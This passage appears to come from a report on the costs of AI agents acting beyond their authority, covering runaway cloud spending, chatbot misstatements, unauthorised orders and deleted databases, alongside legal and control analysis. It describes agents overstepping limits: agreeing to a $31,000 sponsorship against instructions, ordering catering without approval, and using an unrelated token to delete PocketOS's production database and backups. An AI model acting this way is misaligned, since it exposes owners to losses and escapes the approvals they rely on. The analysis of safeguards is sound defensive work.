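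According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the operator had given the agent full access to the AWS account. The agent concluded that it needed five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus equipment to spread the load between them. It then submitted the same order repeatedly and got another set of servers each time. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to their card. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

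AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894 out of goodwill, so the operator recovered 71% of the notional loss. The word "Bankrupted" in Lan Tian's title is a joke. The agent may not be responsible for the whole bill, because members of the network toyed with it for fun, and Lan Tian devotes a section to wasting the agent's AWS traffic.

A loop breaker that counts failures would not have stopped the agent, because its orders succeeded. The agent spent about $4.50 a minute, so a person checking every hour could have stopped it before it spent $300. Requiring approval for the first order could have prevented even that loss if the approver knew what 240 processors were for, though this operator might have said yes. In chat logs that InfoQ quotes, the operator later concluded that "next time a better agent is needed."

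A hard limit wouldn't have depended on the operator's judgement. InfoQ cites Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, who recommends account rules that block expensive types of server. Such rules cap only the price of each server, so the owner also needs to limit the number of servers.

Outsiders with stolen access keys can run up larger bills. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes a trade in such keys, and Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Checking the decisions of the owner's agent would not prevent these losses, because a thief decides to spend the money, but a spending cap helps against both theft and overspending by an agent.

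### Why the alert comes after the money has gone

Cloud providers' budget alerts can miss a loop like the accounting agent's because they react only to costs the billing system has already recorded. AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns customers that they may exceed their threshold before it can notify them. An hour-long loop can begin and end between two updates. If the accounting agent had kept up its pace until an alert arrived eight hours later, the bill would have been $400,000. Automatic budget actions, which can block further spending, use the same delayed data.

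An alert can also fail to cover the spending at all. *Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026) describes a reader of The Register who had set AWS's anomaly detection to report any unusual cost above $100. In April 2026 the reader ran up $30,141.33 using Anthropic's Claude models through AWS without getting an alert. AWS billed those models through its marketplace for outside products, which the detection tool didn't monitor. The documentation mentioned this, but a customer would have had to know that Claude counted as a marketplace product. Nothing in the report suggests that a runaway agent was involved, but an agent stuck in a loop on the same account wouldn't have triggered an alert either. AWS (2026) announced in August that the tool now covers such models.

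Google goes further by offering a cap that blocks spending. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, introduced it in July as protection against infinite loops, among other things. It uses estimated costs, which are available sooner than billed ones, and takes effect "within minutes". PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* puts the delay for a similar cap on Google's Gemini models at about ten minutes, during which customers pay for any excess. At $833 a minute, ten minutes of spending comes to $8,330, which is the basis for the last row of the table. That is far less than $50,000 but still more than forty times the cap.

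Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes other gaps in Google's cap. It applies to only one service in one project, and it limits spending only by calendar month. A firm that normally spends $40,000 a month might reasonably set the cap at $60,000, which a $50,000 loop on the second day of the month wouldn't reach. The cap doesn't switch off servers that are already running, so it wouldn't have ended the charges in a case like DN42's. When it takes effect, it blocks the service for the whole project until someone lifts it or the month ends, so a runaway test agent could shut down a product that customers are using.

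Faster billing data would not have helped Amazon with its own overrun. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, citing the Financial Times, describes a project that used Claude to match author records with products in Amazon's shop. It went 860% over budget, which implies a budget of about $190,000, and nobody noticed for five months. At an even pace, the job would have used up its budget in just over two weeks, so even an alert that came a day late would have been soon enough. Staff blamed deployment mistakes and a lack of spending controls, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon finds cases of AI causing runaway spending on tech projects*. The reports don't describe an agent stuck in a loop. The $1.8m was trivial for Amazon, but it is 36 times the accounting agent's bill.

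Limits on fast loops work best in the software that runs the agent, which can count calls and failures as they happen, without waiting for billing data. The limit can also apply to a single ledger record, for which $200 is generous, without changing the monthly budget. The amount is still hard to choose. At $3.33 a call, $200 pays for only 60 calls, and a hard but legitimate reconciliation might need more. The agent would then stop and wait for an accountant, perhaps overnight.

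## Orders and promises that agents made in their owners' names

An agent with no wallet or cloud account can still put its owner in debt by sending messages. Most contracts need no signature. Once one side accepts the other's offer, each owes what it agreed to. If a restaurant's agent emails a wholesaler to order 40 kilos of salmon and the wholesaler confirms, the restaurant owes the price, even though no payment software has checked the order. The same happens when the agent replies "agreed" to someone else's offer. Even without a contract, a company may have to pay compensation if its software gives a customer false information and the customer reasonably spends money because of it.

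An agent's orders and promises can create debts larger than the owner's bank balance, as services that bill afterwards can. But the owner has more time to act than after a blockchain transfer, because days or weeks can pass between the promise and the payment. In that time the owner can cancel, bargain or refuse to pay.

### The refund that Air Canada's chatbot described

The best evidence comes from a dispute that predates today's agents. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's support chatbot about the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the chatbot's reply that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced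 rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out requests after travel.

Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for about 1,640 Canadian dollars and applied for the refund within a week. Nearly three months later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund. It offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept.

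Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also argued that the page the chatbot had linked to was correct. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. US regulators may take a similar view. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

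Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation. For this claim to succeed, the company must owe the customer a duty of care and carelessly make an untrue or misleading statement, and the customer must reasonably rely on the statement and lose money as a result. Air Canada's liability therefore didn't depend on whether it had given the chatbot permission to promise refunds. It was enough that the company had put the chatbot on its site to answer customers' questions.

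The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages should have been $20 higher, because Rivers made two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour, when he totalled what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost.

The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and the law firm Lerners puts the tribunal's limit for small claims at $5,000. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so a better-prepared company might win a similar case. Another law firm, McMillan, points out in *A Word of Caution* that it isn't clear the chatbot used AI at all. The reasoning would also apply to a language model, though, since Rivers didn't distinguish between a chatbot and a static page.

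Speaking to an employee didn't prevent Moffatt's loss. Moffatt phoned the airline on the day of the first booking, and an employee quoted about $380 per flight, but nothing in evidence showed that the employee explained when to apply. If the chatbot used scripted answers, one person could have checked them against the policy once, before launch. A language model may word its answer differently for every customer, so the company would have to check each reply or have the software show fixed text about refunds.

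The small award is also weak evidence of how large such losses could be. If the same answer had misled 2,000 travellers and the airline had owed each of them $650.88, the total would have been about $1.3 million.

### A sponsorship agreed overnight

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny startup in San Francisco, asked his agent to arrange for him to give a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos, then went to bed. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated. After a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, it secured a place, but it had also agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000.

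This went against Heyneman's original instructions, which the article doesn't quote. The agent may have treated the goal as permission to pay for whatever would achieve it. A human assistant would probably have known that a tiny startup doesn't spend $31,000 on a speech, or waited until morning to ask.

Heyneman couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) to attend. The article mentions no attempt to collect the rest. The realised loss caused by the agent was between nothing and $4,600, depending on whether he would have bought a ticket anyway. Retellings have described the promise as a payment, as in *An AI Agent Just Spent $31K Without Approval*, a blog post by CommBox, which sells customer-service software.

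CommBox also argues that human review doesn't solve the problem because the person sees the decision only after the agent has made it. That is wrong for a negotiation, where an acceptance has no effect until someone sends it. Andrew Lee, the chief executive of Shortwave, which built Heyneman's agent, recommends letting a bot draft any number of emails but blocking it from sending any without a check. Under that rule, Heyneman would have woken up to a few unsent enquiries and no deal, but he would also have lost most of the benefit of an agent that works overnight.

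A compromise would let the agent send questions but require approval before it accepts an offer. This is harder to enforce than a payment cap, because a message like "sounds great, send over the paperwork" may commit the owner without containing a number. A second language model could check for such messages, though it would miss some. Owners can also have their software add a fixed notice to every message, stating that only a named person can agree to a price. The agent could still accept an offer, but the other side would find it much harder to claim that they relied on the acceptance.

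### A catering order from a team of agents

The evidence is thinner for a £1,426 (about $1,900) catering order that Semafor reported in March 2026. Khubair Nazir, a 19-year-old student at Manchester Metropolitan University, was experimenting with a team of seven agents that organised a technology meetup, supervised by three people. One agent, called Gaskell, emailed a Semafor reporter to promote the event. It refused to tell her which other journalists it had contacted, but gave her their names and some of the emails when she asked for the raw logs of its actions. It also revealed that another agent had placed the catering order without approval and lost its email access as a result.

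Semafor spoke to Nazir about the project, but its only stated source for the order is Gaskell's disclosure. Its report doesn't include the other agent's instructions, though an agent helping to plan an event could easily assume that food was part of the job. It also doesn't establish whether the caterer accepted the order, whether anyone paid, or who bore the cost. If the organisers cancelled before the caterer confirmed, they probably owed nothing. Otherwise, they may have owed a sum that would be a serious expense for most students, though trivial for a company.

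The agent sent the order even though three people were supervising only seven agents. A rule requiring approval for any message to a supplier would have caught it, and the approvals would have taken minutes because a meetup has so few suppliers. Removing the agent's email access afterward prevented the next order.

### When an agent's agreement binds its owner

US law accepts that software can make a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, covers programs that act without a person reviewing each step. It recognises a contract between two such programs even if nobody knew the terms. An owner therefore can't escape a deal simply by showing that no human approved it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but it requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

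If a program orders paper whenever stock falls below ten boxes, the order is easy to attribute to the owner, because the owner chose that rule. Heyneman chose only a goal, and his agent broke the instructions that came with it. If a human assistant had made the deal, an American court would ask whether the assistant had actual authority, which depends on what Heyneman had told the assistant to do. Even without actual authority, the deal could bind Heyneman under the doctrine of apparent authority if his own conduct had led the businessman to reasonably believe that the assistant could agree to a price.

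Software isn't a legal person, so courts would have to apply these rules to agents by analogy. Swiss law, rather than English law, might have governed the Davos deal. Applying the rules by analogy would often favour the seller. English law also recognises apparent authority, and a caterer who checked the OpenClaw Manchester website would have found the agent Gaskell listed as the meetup's "Organiser & Host". A different agent placed the order, but a caterer could hardly be expected to know how the team divided its work.

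Rules on mistakes offer the owner limited help. The 1999 act lets a person cancel after making an error with someone else's automated system, if that system gave no chance to correct it. This protects a shopper who types 100 instead of 10, but it doesn't clearly protect an owner whose agent orders 100 by mistake. Under general contract law, a seller who knows that an order must be a mistake often can't enforce it. But £1,426 of food for a meetup looks like an ordinary order, and so would many agents' errors.

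Vague instructions weaken the owner's position further. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The user asked for a booking and set no price limit, so it would be hard to argue that the agent exceeded its authority.

### Refunds from card companies and banks

If the agent has already paid, the user may ask the card company or bank for a refund. US refund rules mainly protect customers against strangers. Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a cardholder owes at most $50 when someone with no actual, implied or apparent authority uses the card. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from personal bank accounts, including debit card payments. It doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it,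 even if that person spent more than the customer allowed. This exception lasts until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. For example, if a parent lends a teenager a debit card for groceries and the teenager buys headphones with it, the parent can't make the bank refund them.

A user could argue that an agent isn't a "person" to whom anyone can lend a card. But if the agent is only a tool, then the user made the purchase, which is no better for the refund claim. The likely results are:

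| What happened | Credit card | Personal bank account |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the card and uses it | The customer owes at most $50 | The customer owes at most $50 if they report it within two business days, and possibly more later |
| An authorised agent buys the right item, but it never arrives | The customer can dispute the charge as a billing error | Regulation E gives no general right to a refund |
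| An authorised agent buys the wrong item, and it arrives as ordered | Probably no right to a refund | Probably no right to a refund |

The last row is uncertain because lawmakers wrote these rules for human users. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the existing rules on unauthorised transactions and consumer payments only partial analogies for autonomous conduct. A summary of Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, likewise calls the legal protections "murky". Card networks and shops may be more generous than the law requires, so returning the item is often the user's best chance of getting the money back. Businesses have even fewer rights because Regulation E doesn't cover their accounts, so the firm whose agent paid a $4,800 invoice twice would have to ask its supplier for the money.

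Financial companies' terms place the risk on customers. Finder reviewed five platforms that offer trading agents (Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull) and found that each leaves the risk of investment decisions with the customer. SIPC, the fund that protects customers of failed US brokers, replaces up to $500,000 in missing assets per customer but doesn't cover trades the customer never intended. Tearsheet, a financial-technology publication, reports that the bank Wells Fargo warns customers that they assume the risk when outside agents access their accounts. Customers who sue the company behind the model may recover little because of the liability caps that Hua and colleagues found, and cryptocurrency owners usually have no bank to ask for help.

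### Three accurate records and no answer

Even a user with a good legal argument needs evidence of what the agent was allowed to do. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order through the user's account, the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment firm has a record of the charge. All three records are accurate, but none of them links the charge to the task the user gave the agent.

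A user typically approves an agent's access to a shopping account once, perhaps weeks before an order. The agent's software then receives a token, a piece of data that it presents to the shop with each request to show that it may use the account, including the checkout. If the user later tells the agent not to buy, that instruction goes to the agent provider, not the retailer. If the agent orders anyway, the retailer receives a valid token and completes the sale. The companies may also use different labels for the same customer, and the retailer may recognise the provider without knowing which agent placed the order.

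Luitel proposes that the provider translate each user's request into specific limits, such as "no purchase", and show them to the user before the agent starts. The provider would then sign a record linking the limits to the user's account, the agent and the task. Every request made during the task would include its reference number, which each company would store in logs that reveal any later edits. At checkout, the retailer would compare the order with the signed limits and refuse it if they didn't match.

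The check at checkout is the most valuable part of the scheme because it would prevent the purchase, while better records would only help settle the dispute afterwards. It would work as a hard limit if the provider had translated the request correctly, but a language model could mistranslate it, and a user in a hurry might approve the result without reading it. The scheme also depends on the seller running the necessary software. The check would not have applied to the Swiss businessman's case, because he was exchanging text messages and there was no checkout.

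Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already records the limits a user approved and the information each company saw. It doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the records. The US standards agency, NIST, is working on how agents can prove their identity and authority, but its February 2026 draft paper starts with agents inside organisations and leaves those from untrusted outside sources for later. According to Luitel, that postpones the case of consumer agents that deal with several companies.

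Better evidence of what an agent did doesn't necessarily change who pays for a loss. Finder reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. But Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for the trade.

### The AI AGENT Act

In August 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026), an industry body with 40 members governed the standard agents use to spend money, and the US government had issued no rules of its own. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July. Biometric Update reports that he has also urged the Treasury to develop rules for agents in financial services.

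The bill would require large online platforms to let a user's chosen agent shop and manage accounts on the same terms as the user. Companies that provide such agents would have to register with the FTC. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, their duties would include following the user's instructions, avoiding foreseeable harm, keeping auditable records in real time and acting with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Users couldn't waive these duties, so a provider might no longer be able to disclaim all responsibility in its terms. The June version, *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), also called for an easy way to revoke an agent's access.

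The bill doesn't settle when an agent's agreement binds its user, or how to divide losses among the user, the seller, the platform and the provider when an agent with valid access does something the user never authorised. The FTC could penalise a provider for breaking its duties, but the user wouldn't necessarily get a refund for the shirt. The bill's access rules cover agents that connect to large platforms, so they probably wouldn't apply to agreements reached by email or text message, such as the Davos sponsorship and perhaps the catering order.

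The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. PolicySoup's tracking page, *S. 5051 (119th)*, still lists it there, with no hearings or amendments. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

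## Deleted databases and outages: losses without a payment

An agent can cost its owner money without paying, ordering or promising anything. If it deletes the database behind a booking system, the company can't take bookings until someone repairs the system. The repair may take days, and some of the data may be lost for good. A spending cap doesn't prevent these losses, because the agent spends nothing. Halamish and Tokarev have collected 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, some of it to the live systems that companies run on.

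### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system that customers don't use. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what followed in the post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

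Some login details didn't match, and the agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the company's hosting provider, Railway. It used an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and didn't know that it also permitted deletion. The agent sent a single request, which Railway's software executed in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and its backups.

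When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation was composed after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but it fits what happened. The agent misunderstood its own situation, as Lobstar Wilde did.

The agent also listed the instructions it had broken, including never to guess and never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's interface, so the second rule, read literally, didn't apply. A sensible employee would have applied it to disks too, but no owner can list every dangerous command in advance. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", which also describes the code freeze that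 another agent ignored in July 2025.

A person approving the request might also have missed the error, because the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Crane proposes making someone type the volume's name, or confirm by text message or email. The name matters because the person could recognize from it that the volume belongs to production. The confirmation also has to reach a person through a channel the agent can't use, or the agent could type the name itself.

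Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers can restrict a token to one project or environment, but concedes that this wasn't obvious when creating one. Even a restricted token might not have saved the database. The restrictions limit where a token works but not whether it can delete data there, and Crane presumably needed a token that worked on the live service to manage its addresses.

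### Thirty hours to a thirty-minute repair

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. The newest backup he could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

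Railway still had the data in separate disaster backups at another site, and according to Abdelwahab the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on screen. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored everything within 30 minutes once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane. If that work had started on Friday afternoon, the rental desks would have had their records when they opened on Saturday. Most of the harm therefore came from the delay in finding someone who knew the backups existed and could restore them.

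The deletion still counts as irreversible, because Crane couldn't undo it alone. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API too. The delay is a good hard limit because it works even if nobody approves the deletion beforehand. However, if a volume is deleted on a Friday afternoon, the delay ends on Sunday afternoon, before many companies' staff are back at work.

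Railway's disaster backups don't cover every deletion. In the Railway help forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a business that teaches science to children asked for the same rescue as PocketOS after a command wiped data inside its live database. The reply called this a very different scenario, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps a snapshot for that. An agent with access to a database can issue either kind of command. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and backups restored only part of the data.

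Neither Crane nor Railway has published a figure for PocketOS's losses. Crane expected matching the payment records with the restored database to take weeks, but he wrote this before Railway recovered the rest of the data. The full recovery probably made most of that work unnecessary, although someone would still have had to merge in any bookings made over the weekend.

### Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times

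Both companies in the PocketOS case agree that the agent deleted the volume, but Amazon and the press disagree about an outage at AWS in December 2025. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system used by customers. Amazon published a rebuttal and also gave statements to the newspaper.

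| Point | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| The agent's part | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | A "coincidence that AI tools were involved" |
| What went wrong | The engineers didn't get the usual second person's approval | An engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Other outages | An earlier one involved another Amazon AI tool | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

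The two accounts of the December outage are compatible, because Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon argues that a person or any other tool with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, which is true. But an engineer trying to fix a live system would seldom start by deleting it, so the agent's choice may still have mattered. Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it gives no figures for mistakes made with or without them.

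Amazon told the Financial Times that the cause "in both instances" was user error, and that the earlier outage hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. Its later denial that the earlier outage affected AWS is consistent with this only if an internal disruption doesn't count. Amazon's internal review of the December outage might show what Kiro proposed and what the engineer approved.

Amazon responded to the outage by requiring peer review for access to production systems. Review by a second engineer could well have prevented the December outage. A reviewer reading Kiro's plan, as the newspaper's sources describe it, would have seen exactly what was about to happen, which the volume number at PocketOS would not have shown.

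The financial loss was probably small. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, which The Decoder identifies as one of two in mainland China. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption, and neither side gives a figure for losses.

Early reports can also attribute a loss to an agent when none was involved. In October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a newspaper's claim that an AI agent had deleted a fully edited season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge*, along with hundreds of days of work. Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but editors had to cut the season again and TV4 postponed the premiere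 to 2027.

### Estimating what an outage costs

A simple estimate of the loss from an outage is:

loss = revenue per hour × hours − delayed sales + repair costs

Delayed sales are purchases that customers make later because the system was down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an online shop normally takes $3,000 an hour. Its agent deletes the order database, and the shop is offline for 12 hours, missing $36,000 in sales. Customers come back and make 40% of those purchases later, worth $14,400. Staff spend 60 hours on repairs at $80 an hour, or $4,800. The loss is then:

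$36,000 − $14,400 + $4,800 = $26,400

This figure is still too high, because the shop kept the goods it didn't sell. If goods cost the shop 70% of their selling price, the $21,600 in lost sales would have earned it $6,480. Adding the repairs gives a realised loss of $11,280. A journalist could honestly report that the same outage cost $36,000.

When an outage also involves lost data, the age of the last backup can matter more than the length of the outage. A rental firm that takes 40 bookings a day would lose 3,600 bookings if it had to restore a 90-day-old backup. At five minutes each, reconstructing them would take an employee 300 hours. With a backup from the previous night, the firm would lose at most 40 bookings, which would take under three and a half hours to re-enter.

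The formula suits a shop better than a company like PocketOS, whose customers pay for subscriptions. Some of them were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them. A subscription business loses most of its money later, if customers leave. In another invented case, ten customers who each pay $300 a month cancel two years earlier than they would have, which costs the company $72,000 in revenue. The rental firms' staff also spent time on manual work that Saturday, and the cost doesn't appear in PocketOS's accounts unless the firms claim compensation.

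Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for a real case. PocketOS's disruption lasted about 30 hours, but Crane doesn't give the company's revenue, the hours its staff worked or the number of customers who left. He calls it a small business, so the loss was probably under $100,000, though this is little more than a guess. For larger companies, one could estimate hourly revenue by dividing annual revenue by the 8,760 hours in a year, but a car rental firm earns much more on a Saturday morning than on a Tuesday night. It can also take weeks to find out which sales were delayed rather than lost.

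A reported loss figure may be impossible to interpret. Crane mentions a "$57K CMS deletion incident" (a CMS is the software that manages a website's content) without explaining whether the sum covers lost sales, repairs or both.

### False records that nobody notices

Staff usually notice a missing database within minutes. If an agent instead writes wrong entries into a working database, nobody may notice for months, and people and programs will act on those entries in the meantime.

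*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested how much models damage documents during long editing jobs. The study gave 19 models documents from 52 professional fields, including computer code, crystallography and music notation, and had them make a series of edits. After 20 interactions, the best models then available (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted 25% of the content on average, and the other models did worse. Stronger models have come out since, so the rate today may well be lower.

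The study found that the errors were sparse and severe, which makes spot checks unreliable, because a person who looks at three edits out of 20 may see three good ones. If the damage had accumulated evenly, each interaction would have corrupted about 1.4% of the content that was still correct, leaving about 75% correct after 20 interactions.

The study measured damage to documents and did not estimate financial losses. In a hypothetical case, a company has an agent copy 800 customer contracts into a new billing system. The agent enters the wrong rate for 24 of them, and the company undercharges each of those customers by $50 a month, or $1,200 a month in total. If an auditor finds the error after 11 months, the shortfall is $13,200, and some customers may refuse to pay it. In the loss bound, t would be 11 months, even though the agent finished its work in an afternoon.

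Backups are less useful here than after a deletion. If the company keeps each night's backup for 30 days, a month after the error every copy contains the wrong rates. Even if the company has kept an older copy, restoring it would erase the correct changes made since. Someone has to find the 24 contracts and fix them individually.

A program can catch some of these errors immediately by comparing the number of contracts and the total monthly charges before and after the copying. In this example, the total would be $1,200 too low. The check would miss errors that cancel out, for example if the agent swapped two customers' rates. A person can also review a list of changes before they take effect. Railway offers this for changes to a customer's servers, and it works well if the list is short. Nobody will carefully read 800 contracts, but a program could compare every rate with the old system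 and show the reviewer only the 24 that differ.

A false record can also defeat a human check on a later payment. Suppose an agent tidying up supplier records replaces one supplier's account number with another's. When a second agent prepares a payment to the first supplier, a clerk compares the account number with the one on record and finds a match. To catch the error, the clerk would have to compare the number with something the first agent hadn't edited, such as the original invoice.

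## Knight Capital, 2012: $460 million lost in 45 minutes by automated trading

The trading software that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent. Knight was a US stockbroker that also traded with its own money. The case is included because the software made millions of trades that nobody checked beforehand, a regulator investigated the result, and no agent incident described so far comes close to $10 million in losses. Most of what follows comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

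### One server out of eight

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of that trading went through a program called SMARS, which split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to different exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and one exchange offered only 300, SMARS could buy those and try to buy the other 700 elsewhere. It needed a count of the shares already bought in order to stop at 1,000.

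An old function in SMARS called Power Peg used to stop sending orders when that count reached the customer's total. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the count, Power Peg would keep sending orders no matter how many shares it had bought. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing started Power Peg.

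In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a retail order service that the New York Stock Exchange was due to open on 1 August. Its engineers wrote new SMARS code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" sent an order to the new service on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

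Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review.

Knight could still have caught the mistake before the market opened on 1 August. At about 8:01, SMARS received orders for pre-market trading, and an internal system began emailing a group of staff messages that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the emails alerts, but the SEC found that Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and that staff generally didn't read them.

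### From 212 orders to four million trades

When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order, in 154 stocks and covering over 397 million shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information.

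Knight lost about $10.2 million a minute, roughly 12,000 times the rate at which the accounting agent ran up its cloud bill. Its staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they searched for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so those servers started running Power Peg too.

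*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists automated rollback among the controls to adopt as lessons from the case. At Knight, though, restoring the previous version spread the fault. A rollback is safe only if the older code can handle the incoming orders. Disconnecting SMARS would have worked whatever the cause.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, which meant it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back. Only an exchange can cancel a completed trade, so Knight couldn't undo the trades itself. Closing the positions cost it $460 million, or about 7% of their combined value, partly because its own trading had moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%. If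 a firm's buying pushes a share from $20 to $22 and the price falls back when the buying stops, the firm loses money on every share it bought above $20.

Authority, speed and time to stop were all large. In the loss bound, the average trade (a) was worth only about $1,660, but SMARS made about 89,000 trades a minute (r) for 45 minutes (t). That comes to $6.65 billion. Knight recovered all but $460 million of it by closing the positions (R). The calculation uses net positions, so the total value traded may have been higher. The reachable funds (F) exceeded Knight's cash because buyers of US shares then had three days to pay.

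Knight's realised loss is better established than the loss in any of the agent cases, and it was about four times the firm's 2011 profit. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss nearly bankrupted the firm. Knight merged with another trading company in July 2013.

A person could usefully have checked the installation. According to the SEC, a simple double-check could have revealed the server that had been missed and averted the whole event. No person could have verified the trades themselves, at almost 1,500 a second. Approving the 212 customer orders wouldn't have helped either, because they were genuine and had nothing wrong with them.

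### A $2 million limit that nothing enforced

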